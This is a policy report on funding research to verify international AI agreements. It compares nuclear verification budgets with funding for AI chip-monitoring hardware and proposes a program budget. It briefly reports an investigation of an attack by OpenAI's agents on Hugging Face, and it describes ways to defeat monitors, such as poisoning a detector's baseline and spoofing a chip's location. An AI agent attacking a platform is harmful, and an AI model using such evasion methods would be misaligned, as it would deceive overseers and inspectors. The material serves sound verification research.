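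The budget documents show only a slight sign of a further shift. In its FY2026 priorities, the Department of Energy wrote that its satellite sensors supported "treaty monitoring and military missions." It omitted "treaty" from the same item for FY2027, although it still mentions test-treaty monitoring elsewhere in that year's document.

Shared missions therefore protect funding for the basic physics, the test sites and the staff, which would cost far too much for arms control to support alone. They do much less to protect the later work of making an instrument that a rival would accept, because few other missions need that work. NNSA's projects already tend to stall at this stage.

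### How secure is the money?

Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency as an independent agency in 1961. In April 1999, the government closed it and moved its work to the State Department. Since then, the State Department, which negotiates treaties, has had to persuade other agencies to pay for the verification methods it needs.

NNSA has far more money, but its funding depends on a new decision by Congress each year. For FY2026, the administration requested 5% less for the nonproliferation account than Congress had provided the year before. House appropriators proposed a 17% cut, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats. The House passed its version of the appropriations bill on September 4, 2025, the Congressional Research Service (2025) reports.

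The final law cut the account by only about 1%, to $2.37 billion, which was $82 million more than the administration had requested. Salem reports in *Minibus that funds NNSA passes Senate, heads to Trump’s desk* that the Senate approved the package by 82 votes to 15. The package also funded science, public lands and many other programs, so the vote does not measure support for verification research.

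For FY2027 the administration requested slightly more for the account, and both armed services committees agreed. House appropriators again proposed a large cut, to 12% below the current level. The Congressional Research Service gives only the account's total under the House appropriators' bill. If they spread the cut evenly across the request, DNN R&D would receive about $715 million, $94 million less than in FY2026. DNN R&D might lose less, because the committee's stated reasons for the cut mainly concern work abroad.

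Staff cuts could also affect the research. Senators at an April 2026 hearing asked NNSA about cuts to the budget and staff of its nonproliferation programs. House appropriators would keep spending on all of NNSA's federal employees at $525 million, 9% below the request. Those employees choose the projects and oversee the laboratories, so losing them could slow new research even if the laboratories' budgets stayed the same.

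Congress has not yet passed a full-year FY2027 appropriation for NNSA, and the extension before the House of Representatives would leave the agency on temporary funding for nearly half the fiscal year.

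## Who funds research on verifying AI agreements today?

Researchers who work on verifying AI agreements want to establish how many AI chips a party has, what it uses them for, and whether the training runs and models it reports are the real ones. Most start with chips because training a leading model takes very large numbers of them. An agreement could, for example, set a threshold on computing power, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) examines whether chip tracking, on-site inspections and other technical measures could enforce such a threshold. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how to check limits on AI research itself.

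Private donors provide most of the money clearly meant for this work. Two of their funding rounds, in 2024 and 2025, totaled between $6 million and $14 million. The British government has paid for related design work and now funds a larger program on a neighboring subject. NNSA does some AI work, but none of it involves verifying agreements about AI.

### The donors

In the second half of 2024, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises a few wealthy donors on grants, held a grant round for a single technology, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. A flexHEG would be a secure processor sealed with an AI chip in a tamper-resistant case. It would check whether the chip's owner was following agreed rules, or enforce them, without revealing anything else about the owner's work.

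The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists $4.1 million in recommended grants. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, was to provide $2.7 million. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, was to provide $1 million, and the entrepreneur Blake Borgeson $0.4 million.

| Recipient | Recommended grant |
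|---|---|
| Earendil (two projects) | $1,342,000 |
| Amodo Design | $1,229,000 |
| University of Southern California | $512,000 |
| TamperSec | $461,000 |
| Oregon State University | $271,000 |
| Worcester Polytechnic Institute and University of Massachusetts Amherst | $233,000 |
| Mila and the Center for AI Safety | $51,000 |

Three companies, Earendil, Amodo and TamperSec, account for 74% of the total. At NNSA's research office, industry's share was under 4% in 2021. All the flexHEG grants provide general support to an organization or a named project. The fund gives no end dates for them and warned that some might not go ahead.

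Four people assessed the applications, using a process that favors projects that excite at least one of them over projects that all of them find acceptable. This makes it easier to fund an unproven idea. The nuclear field has relied on similar funding. For example, a small foundation grant started Princeton's zero-knowledge work before NNSA took it up.

The other dedicated round came from Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors on threats from AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons. Its *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* closed in June 2025 and was expected to award between $2 million and $10 million. Longview wanted mechanisms that developers could put into use within one to five years, and preferred ones that could be added to existing chips. It also offered to pay teams to attack the resulting mechanisms.

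Longview was also considering seed money for a new organization that would only build flexHEGs. According to Longview Philanthropy's *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, the organization would need $2 million to $10 million at the start and would aim to produce working devices in two to three years. The entire call had the same funding range, so the organization could have used up most of the money. The schedule looks short next to the nearly ten years that the IAEA's enrichment monitor took.

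Longview thought a rival state that did not mind being caught could probably defeat the hardware's protections. It thought the hardware would be more useful against a state that wanted to cheat in secret, because a fair chance of detection might deter such a state.

Two other philanthropies fund broader fields that could include some verification research. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) invited proposals on AI governance, including technical governance and international coordination, according to *Request for Proposals*. Schmidt Sciences supports research on understanding and controlling advanced AI, according to *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*. Neither listing shows how much money, if any, went to research on verifying agreements.

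### Public agencies

The clearest public contribution is from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the government set up to fund risky research. ARIA commissioned a three-part study of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs). *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part II* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) set out the technical options, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (2025) explored how states could use flexHEGs in agreements on AI.

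ARIA's current program, *Scaling Trust*, is worth nearly £50 million and aims to let AI agents, meaning systems that act on a user's behalf, deal securely with one another. Some of the research may also be useful for treaties, though that is not the program's purpose. In the *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026), ARIA asks for new ways to establish trust between digital systems and the physical world. An inspector who has to rely on a sensor in someone else's data center has a similar problem. One of the short projects that ARIA funded in the winter of 2025–26 looked at supply-chain data that outsiders can verify cryptographically.

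The US defense research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation have a joint initiative called AI Forge, according to the grants service Granted. They asked researchers to submit ideas by June 2026 on how to interpret AI models, control them, and make them resist attack. The initiative is not about checking whether a state has kept an agreement, though better tools for examining models could one day help inspectors.

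| Funder | Amount | Timing | Length of award | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $4.1 million in total | Second half of 2024 | Not given | Hardware for verifying AI agreements |
| Longview Philanthropy | $2–10 million in total (expected) | Closed June 2025 | Not given | Hardware for verifying AI use |
| Coefficient Giving | Typically $200,000–$2 million a year per grant | Closed January 2026 | 1–2 years | AI governance |
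| Schmidt Sciences | Up to $1 million, or $1 million to more than $5 million, per project | Closed May 2026 | 1–3 years | AI safety |
| ARIA | Nearly £50 million in total; £100,000–£3 million per team | First deadline March 2026, now rolling | 3–18 months, renewable | Secure dealings between AI agents |

The table leaves out several bodies that could be paying for relevant research:

- the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's office for testing AI
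- IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence agencies
- Britain's AI Security Institute
- AI companies and chip makers, which already spend heavily on hardware security

Chip makers and intelligence agencies may be spending money on this research despite their absence here. One project at a large chip maker could cost more than both dedicated funding rounds combined, and some of the intelligence agencies' work would be secret.

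### Recognizing hidden training from a chip's power supply

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) describes a laboratory test with a current sensor clamped to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200, a chip for training and running AI models. Amodo Design, which received one of the largest flexHEG grants, hosted the chip. The grant was for general support, so it may have helped pay for the setup.

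The test assumes that the chip's owner has promised to use it only for inference, meaning running a finished model, and otherwise to leave it idle. The inspector first records the current during permitted work. Software then scores each five-second stretch of later recordings by how much it differs from the permitted work, and flags any stretch that scores above a threshold. The software needs no examples of training.

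The software flagged at least 99.9% of the stretches that contained training, including training disguised in five different ways. In one trial the chip switched between permitted inference and short bursts of training. The software detected all 188 bursts, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

Earlier studies had trained software on examples of both kinds of work. That software was about as accurate on ordinary training, but Kimpson notes that its detection rate fell as low as 43% for some disguises it had not seen before. An inspector who relies on this method has to guess which disguises the other side will use, so that the software can be trained on examples of them.

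Kimpson's method has a different weakness. The inspector sets the threshold so that 95% of a recording of permitted work falls below it. Suppose the owner secretly runs some training during that recording. Once training makes up 5% of it, the threshold rises to the level of the training scores. Kimpson added 18 stretches of training to 340 stretches of permitted work, a share of

18 / (18 + 340) = 5.03%

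and detection of one kind of hidden training fell to zero. In this example, a minute and a half of training, slipped into a recording of about half an hour, was enough to blind the monitor. Nothing would alert the inspector, because the monitor still raised no alarm during permitted work and still recognized training that ran openly. A fake reference warhead poses the same danger to warhead inspectors.

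This work is at about TRL 3 or 4. The measurement works in a laboratory, but only on one chip and with a model of 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The owner could not touch the sensor and did not adapt the disguises to the detector. The next big step would be a trial in a working data center with many chips and an owner trying hard to cheat.

### Confirming where a chip is

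Longview also wanted a better way to check a chip's location. A server in a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second, so if the reply takes t seconds, the chip's distance d in kilometers can be at most

d = 200,000 × t / 2

A reply within five milliseconds means the chip is no more than 500 kilometers away. The owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster.

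The owner could still extract the secret key that identifies the chip and use it to let another device answer from an approved location. Longview Philanthropy listed this among the problems that researchers had yet to assess. By 2025 other developers had built a first prototype, which depended on the server's main processor not being compromised. That puts the method at about TRL 4.

Unlike most treaty hardware, technology that checks a chip's location is also useful outside a treaty. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips, and location checks would help officials find smuggled ones. A government might therefore pay for this technology even if it expects no agreement on AI.

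### Recording what goes in and out of a data center

Other researchers want to monitor a whole data center through its network cables. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the underlying idea, called compute accounting. A data center with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If its owner can show what the chips did for 7 million of those hours, the remaining 200,000 are too few for a banned training run that needs a million.

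The inspector must be able to trust the owner's account of those 7 million hours. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes devices that fingerprint all the data entering and leaving the machines. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* says such devices, called network taps, could sit at the edge of an existing data center or on the connections inside it. They would not reveal whether a party had other chips hidden elsewhere.

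Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, combines the taps with other equipment in a design for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. An inspection would go as follows:

1. The taps give the inspector only the fingerprints, while the owner keeps the data.
2. The inspector later picks some fingerprints at random, and the owner has to produce the matching data.
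3. Computers from both sides, isolated in a guarded part of the building, repeat the work and compare their results.
4. The computers release only an answer whose form both sides agreed on beforehand.

Cankaya cites two information barriers from nuclear arms control, CIVET and TRIS, as precedents for the last step, so the nuclear research is already somewhat useful to people working on AI.

Random checks make the design affordable. If a fraction f of the reported work is false, the chance that n random checks all miss it is

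(1 − f)ⁿ

With f at 1%, 300 checks would miss the cheating only about 5% of the time.

Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the guarded computers, but they are slow. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one chip to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens (short pieces of text). At that speed, 300 such proofs would take the chip about 67 hours, and the leading models are much larger.

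The full design is at about TRL 2. Cankaya calls it a working draft and invites experts to find its flaws before anyone tries to break it in a laboratory. The goal is equipment that adds less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, to the cost of the chips it monitors and that technicians could install within weeks or months. Cankaya thinks the field lacks people and a shared idea of what to build.

FlexHEGs were at about the same level when Petrie and Aarne described the options in April 2025, although recipients of the 2024 grants may have built prototypes since. These ratings are estimates based on the published work. They fit *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which concludes that such methods are feasible in principle but "unevenly mature in practice." All of this research is either at the stage where DNN R&D normally starts funding nuclear research or just before the point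 where it normally stops.

### What NNSA does on AI

NNSA has two activities that people might mistake for AI verification. In one, its counterterrorism program finds out what information the most advanced AI models contain about nuclear and radiological weapons, using experts who can judge a model's answers at the necessary level of classification. The Department of Energy wants to develop and keep such experts in FY2027. Their work can show whether a model would help someone build a bomb, but not whether its developer or a foreign government is keeping an agreement.

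The other activity is support for export controls. NPAC plans to strengthen the national laboratories' equipment and staff so that they can help the government design and apply controls on semiconductors and the machines that make them. It also expects to provide about 10,000 technical reviews of export license applications for all kinds of goods in FY2027. Export controls are rules that a country imposes on its own sellers to keep technology from a rival that has not agreed to any limit and does not admit inspectors.

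Neither activity is AI treaty verification, and the department's FY2027 priorities for the nonproliferation account do not mention it. The department otherwise treats AI as a tool that could help the United States detect foreign weapons programs or help other countries hide them.

### Comparing the sums

The two dedicated rounds total between $6.1 million and $14.1 million, depending on how much Longview awarded. If that money pays for two years of work, it is roughly $3 million to $7 million a year. NNSA's main budget lines for nuclear monitoring and verification totaled $911.5 million in FY2026, at least 130 times as much.

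That comparison makes the gap look wider than it is, because much of the nuclear money pays for other work. NPAC's Warhead Verification Program, which prepares specifically for future treaties, had $5 million a year when the National Academies reviewed it. The Michigan verification consortium received about the same. AI verification therefore already has about as much money as the nuclear work that only a treaty would use.

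The warhead researchers get much more for their $5 million, however, because they can use the laboratories' existing plutonium, buildings and staff with security clearances. AI researchers can buy chips and ordinary electronics on the open market, which is an advantage, but the funders in the table do not provide anything like a permanent test site.

The AI total is also less certain than the nuclear one. It counts recommended and expected grants, not confirmed payments, and it excludes whatever the broader programs spend on verification. If even a tenth of ARIA's £50 million were useful for treaties, the total would rise by £5 million.

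### Proposals for public money

Much of the public debate in 2026 has been about checking AI companies within the United States. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that California's legislature passed SB 813, a bill under which the state would certify independent organizations to verify AI by 2028. Someone would still have to pay for the work those organizations do.

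Last summer METR, an independent evaluator, investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigation used $400,000 worth of AI processing, and Stan reports that it ran on credits OpenAI had paid for. Two governments that distrusted each other would be unlikely to accept an arrangement in which the party being investigated helps pay for the investigation.

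In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington research group, proposed a way around this problem. Its paper *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* calls for a body that would accredit and fund evaluators, because safety claims currently depend on tests by the companies themselves or by contractors they choose. Such a body could give evaluators steadier income and more independence. But they would be evaluating the safety of AI models, which would not require them to develop instruments that a foreign government would allow into its data centers.

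Another think tank, IFP, is closer to the treaty problem. Its *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* argues for building a tamper-proof enclosure and a separate checking processor into AI chips, much like a flexHEG. It calls purely cryptographic methods "egregiously expensive" for AI at present. It presents the hardware as a way to spread AI faster, which gives governments and chip makers a commercial reason to develop it.

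None of these is a plan for a public research program on verifying AI agreements. Such a plan could still exist among the many AI bills that Congress considered in 2025 and 2026, or in the budget requests of agencies other than NNSA.

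## Which parts of this funding model would suit AI verification research?

An AI verification program could usefully copy NNSA's test sites, which many research teams share, and its steady funding for training students. It should not copy NNSA's practice of leaving most instruments as laboratory prototypes. It would also need more short contracts than NNSA uses, because AI changes much faster than nuclear weapons do.

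The case for funding verification research before negotiations begin depends on four claims: the methods take longer to develop than a political opening lasts, proven methods widen the range of agreements governments can negotiate, no market will pay for the work, and there must already be experts when talks begin. Each claim is true of only some of the research.

### Would the methods be ready in time?

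*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) compares the likely problems of checking an AI treaty with problems that nuclear inspectors have already overcome. The AI problems look no worse, but only if researchers first develop secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing their owners' data, and governments first set up a limited inspection system that they can expand quickly.

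The advice to start small comes from nuclear history. All the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones. But a weak system can fail before anyone strengthens it. The IAEA's early inspections repeatedly missed secret facilities, and governments greatly strengthened the inspections only after Iraq had nearly built a bomb.

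*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates how long several methods would take.

| Method | Estimated time | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Could start immediately | Needs access to data centers |
| Software that recognizes what chips are doing from power use and similar data | Under 2 years | Mass-producing the sensors could take months to years |
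| Secure processors added to existing chips or servers | 1–3 years | Includes design and testing |
| New chips with stronger security | 2–5 years | Includes replacing most chips in use |
| Chips that can run models but not train them | At least 2 years | Mass production would take longer |
| A data center that both sides trust | Possibly years | Needs collaboration between the two sides |

Two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made these rough judgements in November 2024. The judgements may be optimistic, given that the IAEA's enrichment monitor took nearly ten years.

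Nobody knows how long a political opening on AI would last. The first test-ban talks ran for five years before the 1963 treaty, and Project Vela produced its best method slightly too late for the treaty. Five years would probably be enough to develop add-on processors and just enough to develop new chips. If the opening lasted only two years, negotiators could count on neither unless the work had already begun.

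But negotiators would not have to wait for all this equipment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that physical access can often substitute for technology. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance, three of which rely on people: whistleblower programs, interviews and intelligence. These need little preparation, although nobody knows how well they would work against a government determined to cheat. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* adds search warrants and reviews of training code to the options.

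AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* makes the strongest case against the need for preparation, arguing that the United States could make its own companies slow down today with almost no setup. That is plausible for US companies, since the government can compel them to cooperate, but it has no such power over Chinese companies. Without good equipment, its inspectors would have to ask for much more access to Chinese data centers. Early research is therefore most valuable for agreements between rivals who want to let inspectors see as little as possible.

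### Would better methods widen what governments can negotiate?

The test-ban treaties of 1974 and 1996 suggest that proven verification methods can remove an obstacle for governments that already want a deal, but do not make governments want one.

Daley argues that better monitoring could make agreement harder. Software that detects a banned training run may also reveal a laboratory's schedule or show how quickly a country could mobilize its chips. The inspected country then provides less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand more access, which worsens the fear of spying.

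The part of the model best suited to AI verification is funding research on what sensitive information each method reveals, as well as what it detects. Daley wants researchers to test how much an inspector could learn by asking many questions and combining the answers with other information. A funding office could require this test before paying to develop a method further. Some information would still leak, and the inspected government would have to decide how much it could accept.

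### Would companies pay for the research anyway?

Companies will pay for some AI verification research. Baker and colleagues note that certain security features are already common in AI chips because they protect customers from hackers. Checks on a chip's location are also useful for enforcing export controls.

In treaty verification, the chip designer, the manufacturer and the cloud provider might all be helping their government deceive the inspector. A company that rents computing power usually trusts at least one of them. Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts, and many of the computer security specialists among them said this differed from the threats they normally consider. In early 2025, most of the research problems on the team's list were receiving little or no work.

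RAND, which published the study, received support from Jaan Tallinn and Longview, who have also funded verification hardware or organized funding for it. RAND says its donors do not influence its findings. The explanation for the gap is convincing in any case, because a cloud customer has little reason to buy protection against a conspiracy by the entire supply chain.

Public money should therefore go to work that would be needed only for an agreement. This includes small computer clusters that both sides can guard, devices that a rival's engineers can take apart, and ways to detect code written to fool an inspector. It also includes red teams, which are paid to try to defeat a method before a real adversary does.

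### Do the experts have to exist beforehand?

NNSA pays to preserve enrichment skills that few Americans can now learn on the job. In AI, by contrast, companies employ many people who design chips and run data centers. The field is short of people with these skills who also understand inspections and can plan for cheating by a government.

An AI verification program should offer fellowships to working engineers as well as students. An experienced security engineer might learn what treaty inspectors need in a year, whereas a new doctoral student would take about five. If the government waited for talks to begin before funding its first students, and the opportunity to negotiate lasted five years, most of them would graduate around the time it ended.

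The need for expertise would continue after an agreement. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, studied five international security arrangements and concluded that the bodies running an AI agreement would need strong technical staff to keep up with new developments.

### Can a five-year award keep up with AI?

Five years is a long time in AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of about three each year. If that continued for t years, a limit that started at C operations would have to fall to

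C / 3ᵗ

to cover models of the same ability. Over a five-year award, the factor is 3⁵, or 243. A limit of 10²⁶ operations would have to drop to about 4 × 10²³. An instrument that could detect only the larger run might be obsolete before the award ended.

This is a good reason not to fix a research plan for five years, but a weaker reason not to fund people for that long. An AI program could release money yearly, as NNSA does for its consortia, and change research subjects at each release while still letting students finish their degrees. It could also favor methods that account for everything a chip does, because inspectors could still use them if the limit fell.

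Daley also wants short research cycles that agencies can revise, because the two decades of testing behind the comprehensive test ban would be far too slow for AI.

Another objection is that a government might save money by waiting, if AI can soon design verification tools cheaply. Lehane (2026) writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI's agents can complete some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days.

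AI would speed up software development and the search for flaws, and a new program should give its researchers a generous budget for using it. But AI would do less to speed up the manufacture and installation of equipment, or the examination of that equipment by a rival's experts. Chinese experts would also have reason to distrust a device designed by an American company's AI. And if AI speeds up its own development, governments may need an agreement sooner. These are reasons to start the slowest steps now and leave some of the software until later.

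### What if the companies have the chips and the people?

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, by Fujimoto and Benz (2026) of the national laboratory PNNL, points out that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, whereas private companies lead the development of AI. NNSA can test a warhead instrument at Pantex because the government owns the plant. A public AI program could buy enough chips for early experiments, but would eventually need to use a company's data center for realistic trials.

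Companies have recently shown some willingness to give outsiders access. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to host independent evaluators from several organizations and give them access similar to that of its own risk teams. That access would help evaluators check safety practices, but it does not include permission to attach new equipment to a data center. A company can also withdraw access it gives voluntarily. The funding office should therefore get companies' written agreement to host trials before it pays for equipment that depends on those trials, and Congress could require access if companies refused.

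Pay is a harder problem, because AI companies can offer engineers and new graduates far more than a university or national laboratory can. A program could contract with private firms to pay market rates for the few specialists it needs most. It could also recruit from outside AI. Baker and colleagues think computer security experience would be especially useful.

Graduates who leave for AI companies could still help with verification, because those companies would have to install and operate the equipment. But if nearly all graduates left, the government would have few people who could judge whether the equipment worked.

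### Secrecy and a rival's trust

If researchers publish their methods, both sides can check them for flaws, but a cheater can study them too. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some details and keeping others secret. Daley proposes that a panel trusted by both sides carry out the most sensitive tests and release only its conclusions and an estimate of how uncertain they are.

Research on any device that a rival would have to accept should be published by default. University consortia are useful here because all their work is unclassified. But NNSA's limit on fellowships for foreign students would be a mistake for most AI verification research, since few of the researchers would need a security clearance.

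Even a published American design might not satisfy Chinese experts. The best technical response is to reduce what they have to take on trust. For instance, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a way to record a data center's traffic without relying on a processor that both sides trust.

The best institutional response is joint testing, which could begin unofficially. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that an American verification project consider working with Britain's Safeguarded AI project. British scientists might find flaws that Americans had missed, but Beijing would not regard them as neutral. A red team in a country that both sides trust would be more persuasive. If even that proved impossible, American-funded researchers could still build good prototypes, but they might have to redesign them substantially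 once Chinese engineers had examined them.

### Is there a political opening now?

The clearest request for public research came from AI company employees in July 2026. More than 1,200 of them signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier," according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The statement asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for slowing AI development, though it did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

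On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents this proposal as a starting point for shared safety standards.

Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. A model reads text in short pieces and gives each possible next piece a probability. If it gave the pieces that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

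L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + … + ln p_N)

perplexity = e^L

where L is called the loss. A model that always gave the correct piece a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Lower scores are better.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say what the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what the penalty would be for breaking it. Their proposal is therefore still far from something an inspector could verify.

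Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he doubts that loss would work as a limit by itself. Companies measure loss after the first stage of training, so it doesn't capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards good results. Companies could game the measure, and a limit on it would push them to do more reinforcement learning.

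Some evidence supports Kaplan's concern. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a general index of ability still rose 52% as fast as scores for the best downloadable models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same were true of the leading companies' private models, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it is, particularly if a limit led companies to concentrate on other kinds of training.

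Publishing these scores also gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, whom Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. An agreement between companies would need a way to confirm that a score was accurate and belonged to the model the company was actually using, without revealing more. Such an agreement would give verification researchers a customer sooner than a treaty would. The system for confirming scores would also be the kind of limited system that Baker recommends building first.

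None of this is a negotiation between governments, and the agreement between Washington and Beijing that Daley discusses is hypothetical. The proposals are a reason to begin a modest program now and to include companies in its trials, but not to design it around perplexity, which Anthropic has already said is inadequate by itself.

### A laboratory, universities or short contracts?

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* proposes a verification project at a Department of Energy national laboratory. The project would develop new hardware and adapt existing methods, such as on-site inspections. The table compares this option with university consortia and with prizes and short contracts.

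| | National laboratory | University consortia | Prizes and short contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Secure buildings, cleared staff and inspection experience, but would need to obtain chips | Can work openly with foreign experts, but have few large clusters | Can reach companies and independent security experts |
| Speed | Slow to set up, then lasting | About five years to train a doctoral student | Months |
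| Independence | Low, because the government owns it | Moderate, though they rely on government money | Varies with the contractor |
| Path to use | Good if somebody pays to finish the equipment | Weak without a partner | Weak without a later buyer |

A national laboratory would be the best place for a permanent test site. It could guard the equipment, and its nuclear experts know what happens when a host country objects to an instrument. But giving a laboratory all the money would again leave researchers advising on work they hope to do. It also would not ensure that inspectors received any usable technology, judging by how few NNSA technologies GAO counted in use.

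Prizes work best when success is easy to judge. For example, an office could pay anyone who gets false data past a network monitor. Prizes can also attract new methods, as NNSA's public radiation-detection competition did. They are less useful for a device that needs years of repairs and negotiations after it first works.

Short contracts could also pay for simple tools that need no government's permission. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for AI equivalents of 24 tools that the IAEA uses. One of the easiest would be a public database of news, company announcements, research papers and chip shipments, which independent researchers could build by themselves. Mandatory lists of all the hardware in a data center would be much harder, because some central body would need the power to demand them.

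Combining these designs makes more sense than using any one alone. Universities would train people and do open research, short contracts would bring in new ideas and attacks, and a national laboratory would run the test site. One office outside the laboratories would hold the money and decide which prototypes to develop further.

NNSA could run that office, although verifying AI agreements is not among its current priorities. Baker and colleagues mention DARPA and the government AI safety institutes as possible funders. Whichever agency runs the office should have to plan with the State Department and should be allowed to fund work beyond TRL 4, which DNN R&D generally cannot do.

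### What might a program cost?

The budget below, in millions of dollars a year, starts with a small first year and grows to a full program. The $5 million for a consortium is NNSA's usual figure, and the $10 million for short contracts matches DNN R&D's fund for risky ideas. The other figures are illustrative assumptions.

| Item | First year | Full program | Assumptions for the full program |
|---|---|---|---|
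| University consortia | 5 | 15 | Three at $5 million each |
| Test data center | 3 | 20 | 1,000 chips, electricity, staff and security |
| Red teams | 4 | 12 | Three teams of eight people, at $500,000 a person |
| Office for the middle stage of development | 3 | 23 | Ten staff at $300,000 each, plus $10 million for each of two prototypes |
| Prizes and short contracts | 10 | 10 | Many small awards |
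| Total | 25 | 80 | |

The price of chips is the largest uncertainty in the test data center's budget. At $50,000 each, including servers and networking, 1,000 chips would cost $50 million, or $12.5 million a year if they lasted four years. Electricity would cost about $1.3 million a year at ten cents a kilowatt-hour if each chip used 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling. The other $6.2 million of the center's annual budget would pay for staff, the building and guards. If chips cost twice as much, the full program would cost $92.5 million a year.

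Renting 1,000 chips for a year instead, at an assumed $3 an hour each, would cost about $26 million. Rented chips would be easier to replace with newer ones, but few cloud companies would let researchers open the machines and attach devices. A thousand chips would be far fewer than a leading company uses, though many more than the single chip in Kimpson's recent test. In the first year, 64 chips would be enough to find out whether the devices worked across several machines.

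Baker and colleagues recommend initial development and pilot programs, then world-class red teams, then manufacturing. That order saves the best attackers' time, but a small red team should start in the first year so that it can find basic mistakes in a design while it is still on paper, before anyone spends $10 million on a prototype.

The full program would cost about 9% of what NNSA's main nuclear monitoring and verification budget lines received in FY2026. That cost would be at least 11 times the $3 million to $7 million a year that the two dedicated philanthropic funding rounds may be providing. The field might not have enough good researchers to spend that much immediately, which is another reason to start with $25 million.

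Whether even the smaller sum is worthwhile depends on how likely the research is to matter. Let p be the chance that it makes possible an agreement that would otherwise fail, V the value of that agreement, and C the cost of the program. The program is worth funding if

p × V > C

Ten years would cost $745 million, assuming one year at $25 million and nine at $80 million. The agreement would have to be worth more than about $15 billion if p were 5%, or more than $745 billion if p were 0.1%. Someone who expects AI to cause a major international catastrophe might accept either figure, but someone who thinks the United States and China will never agree on limits should reject both. Congress could fund the first year without settling that disagreement, then stop if companies refused access or the red team defeated every design.
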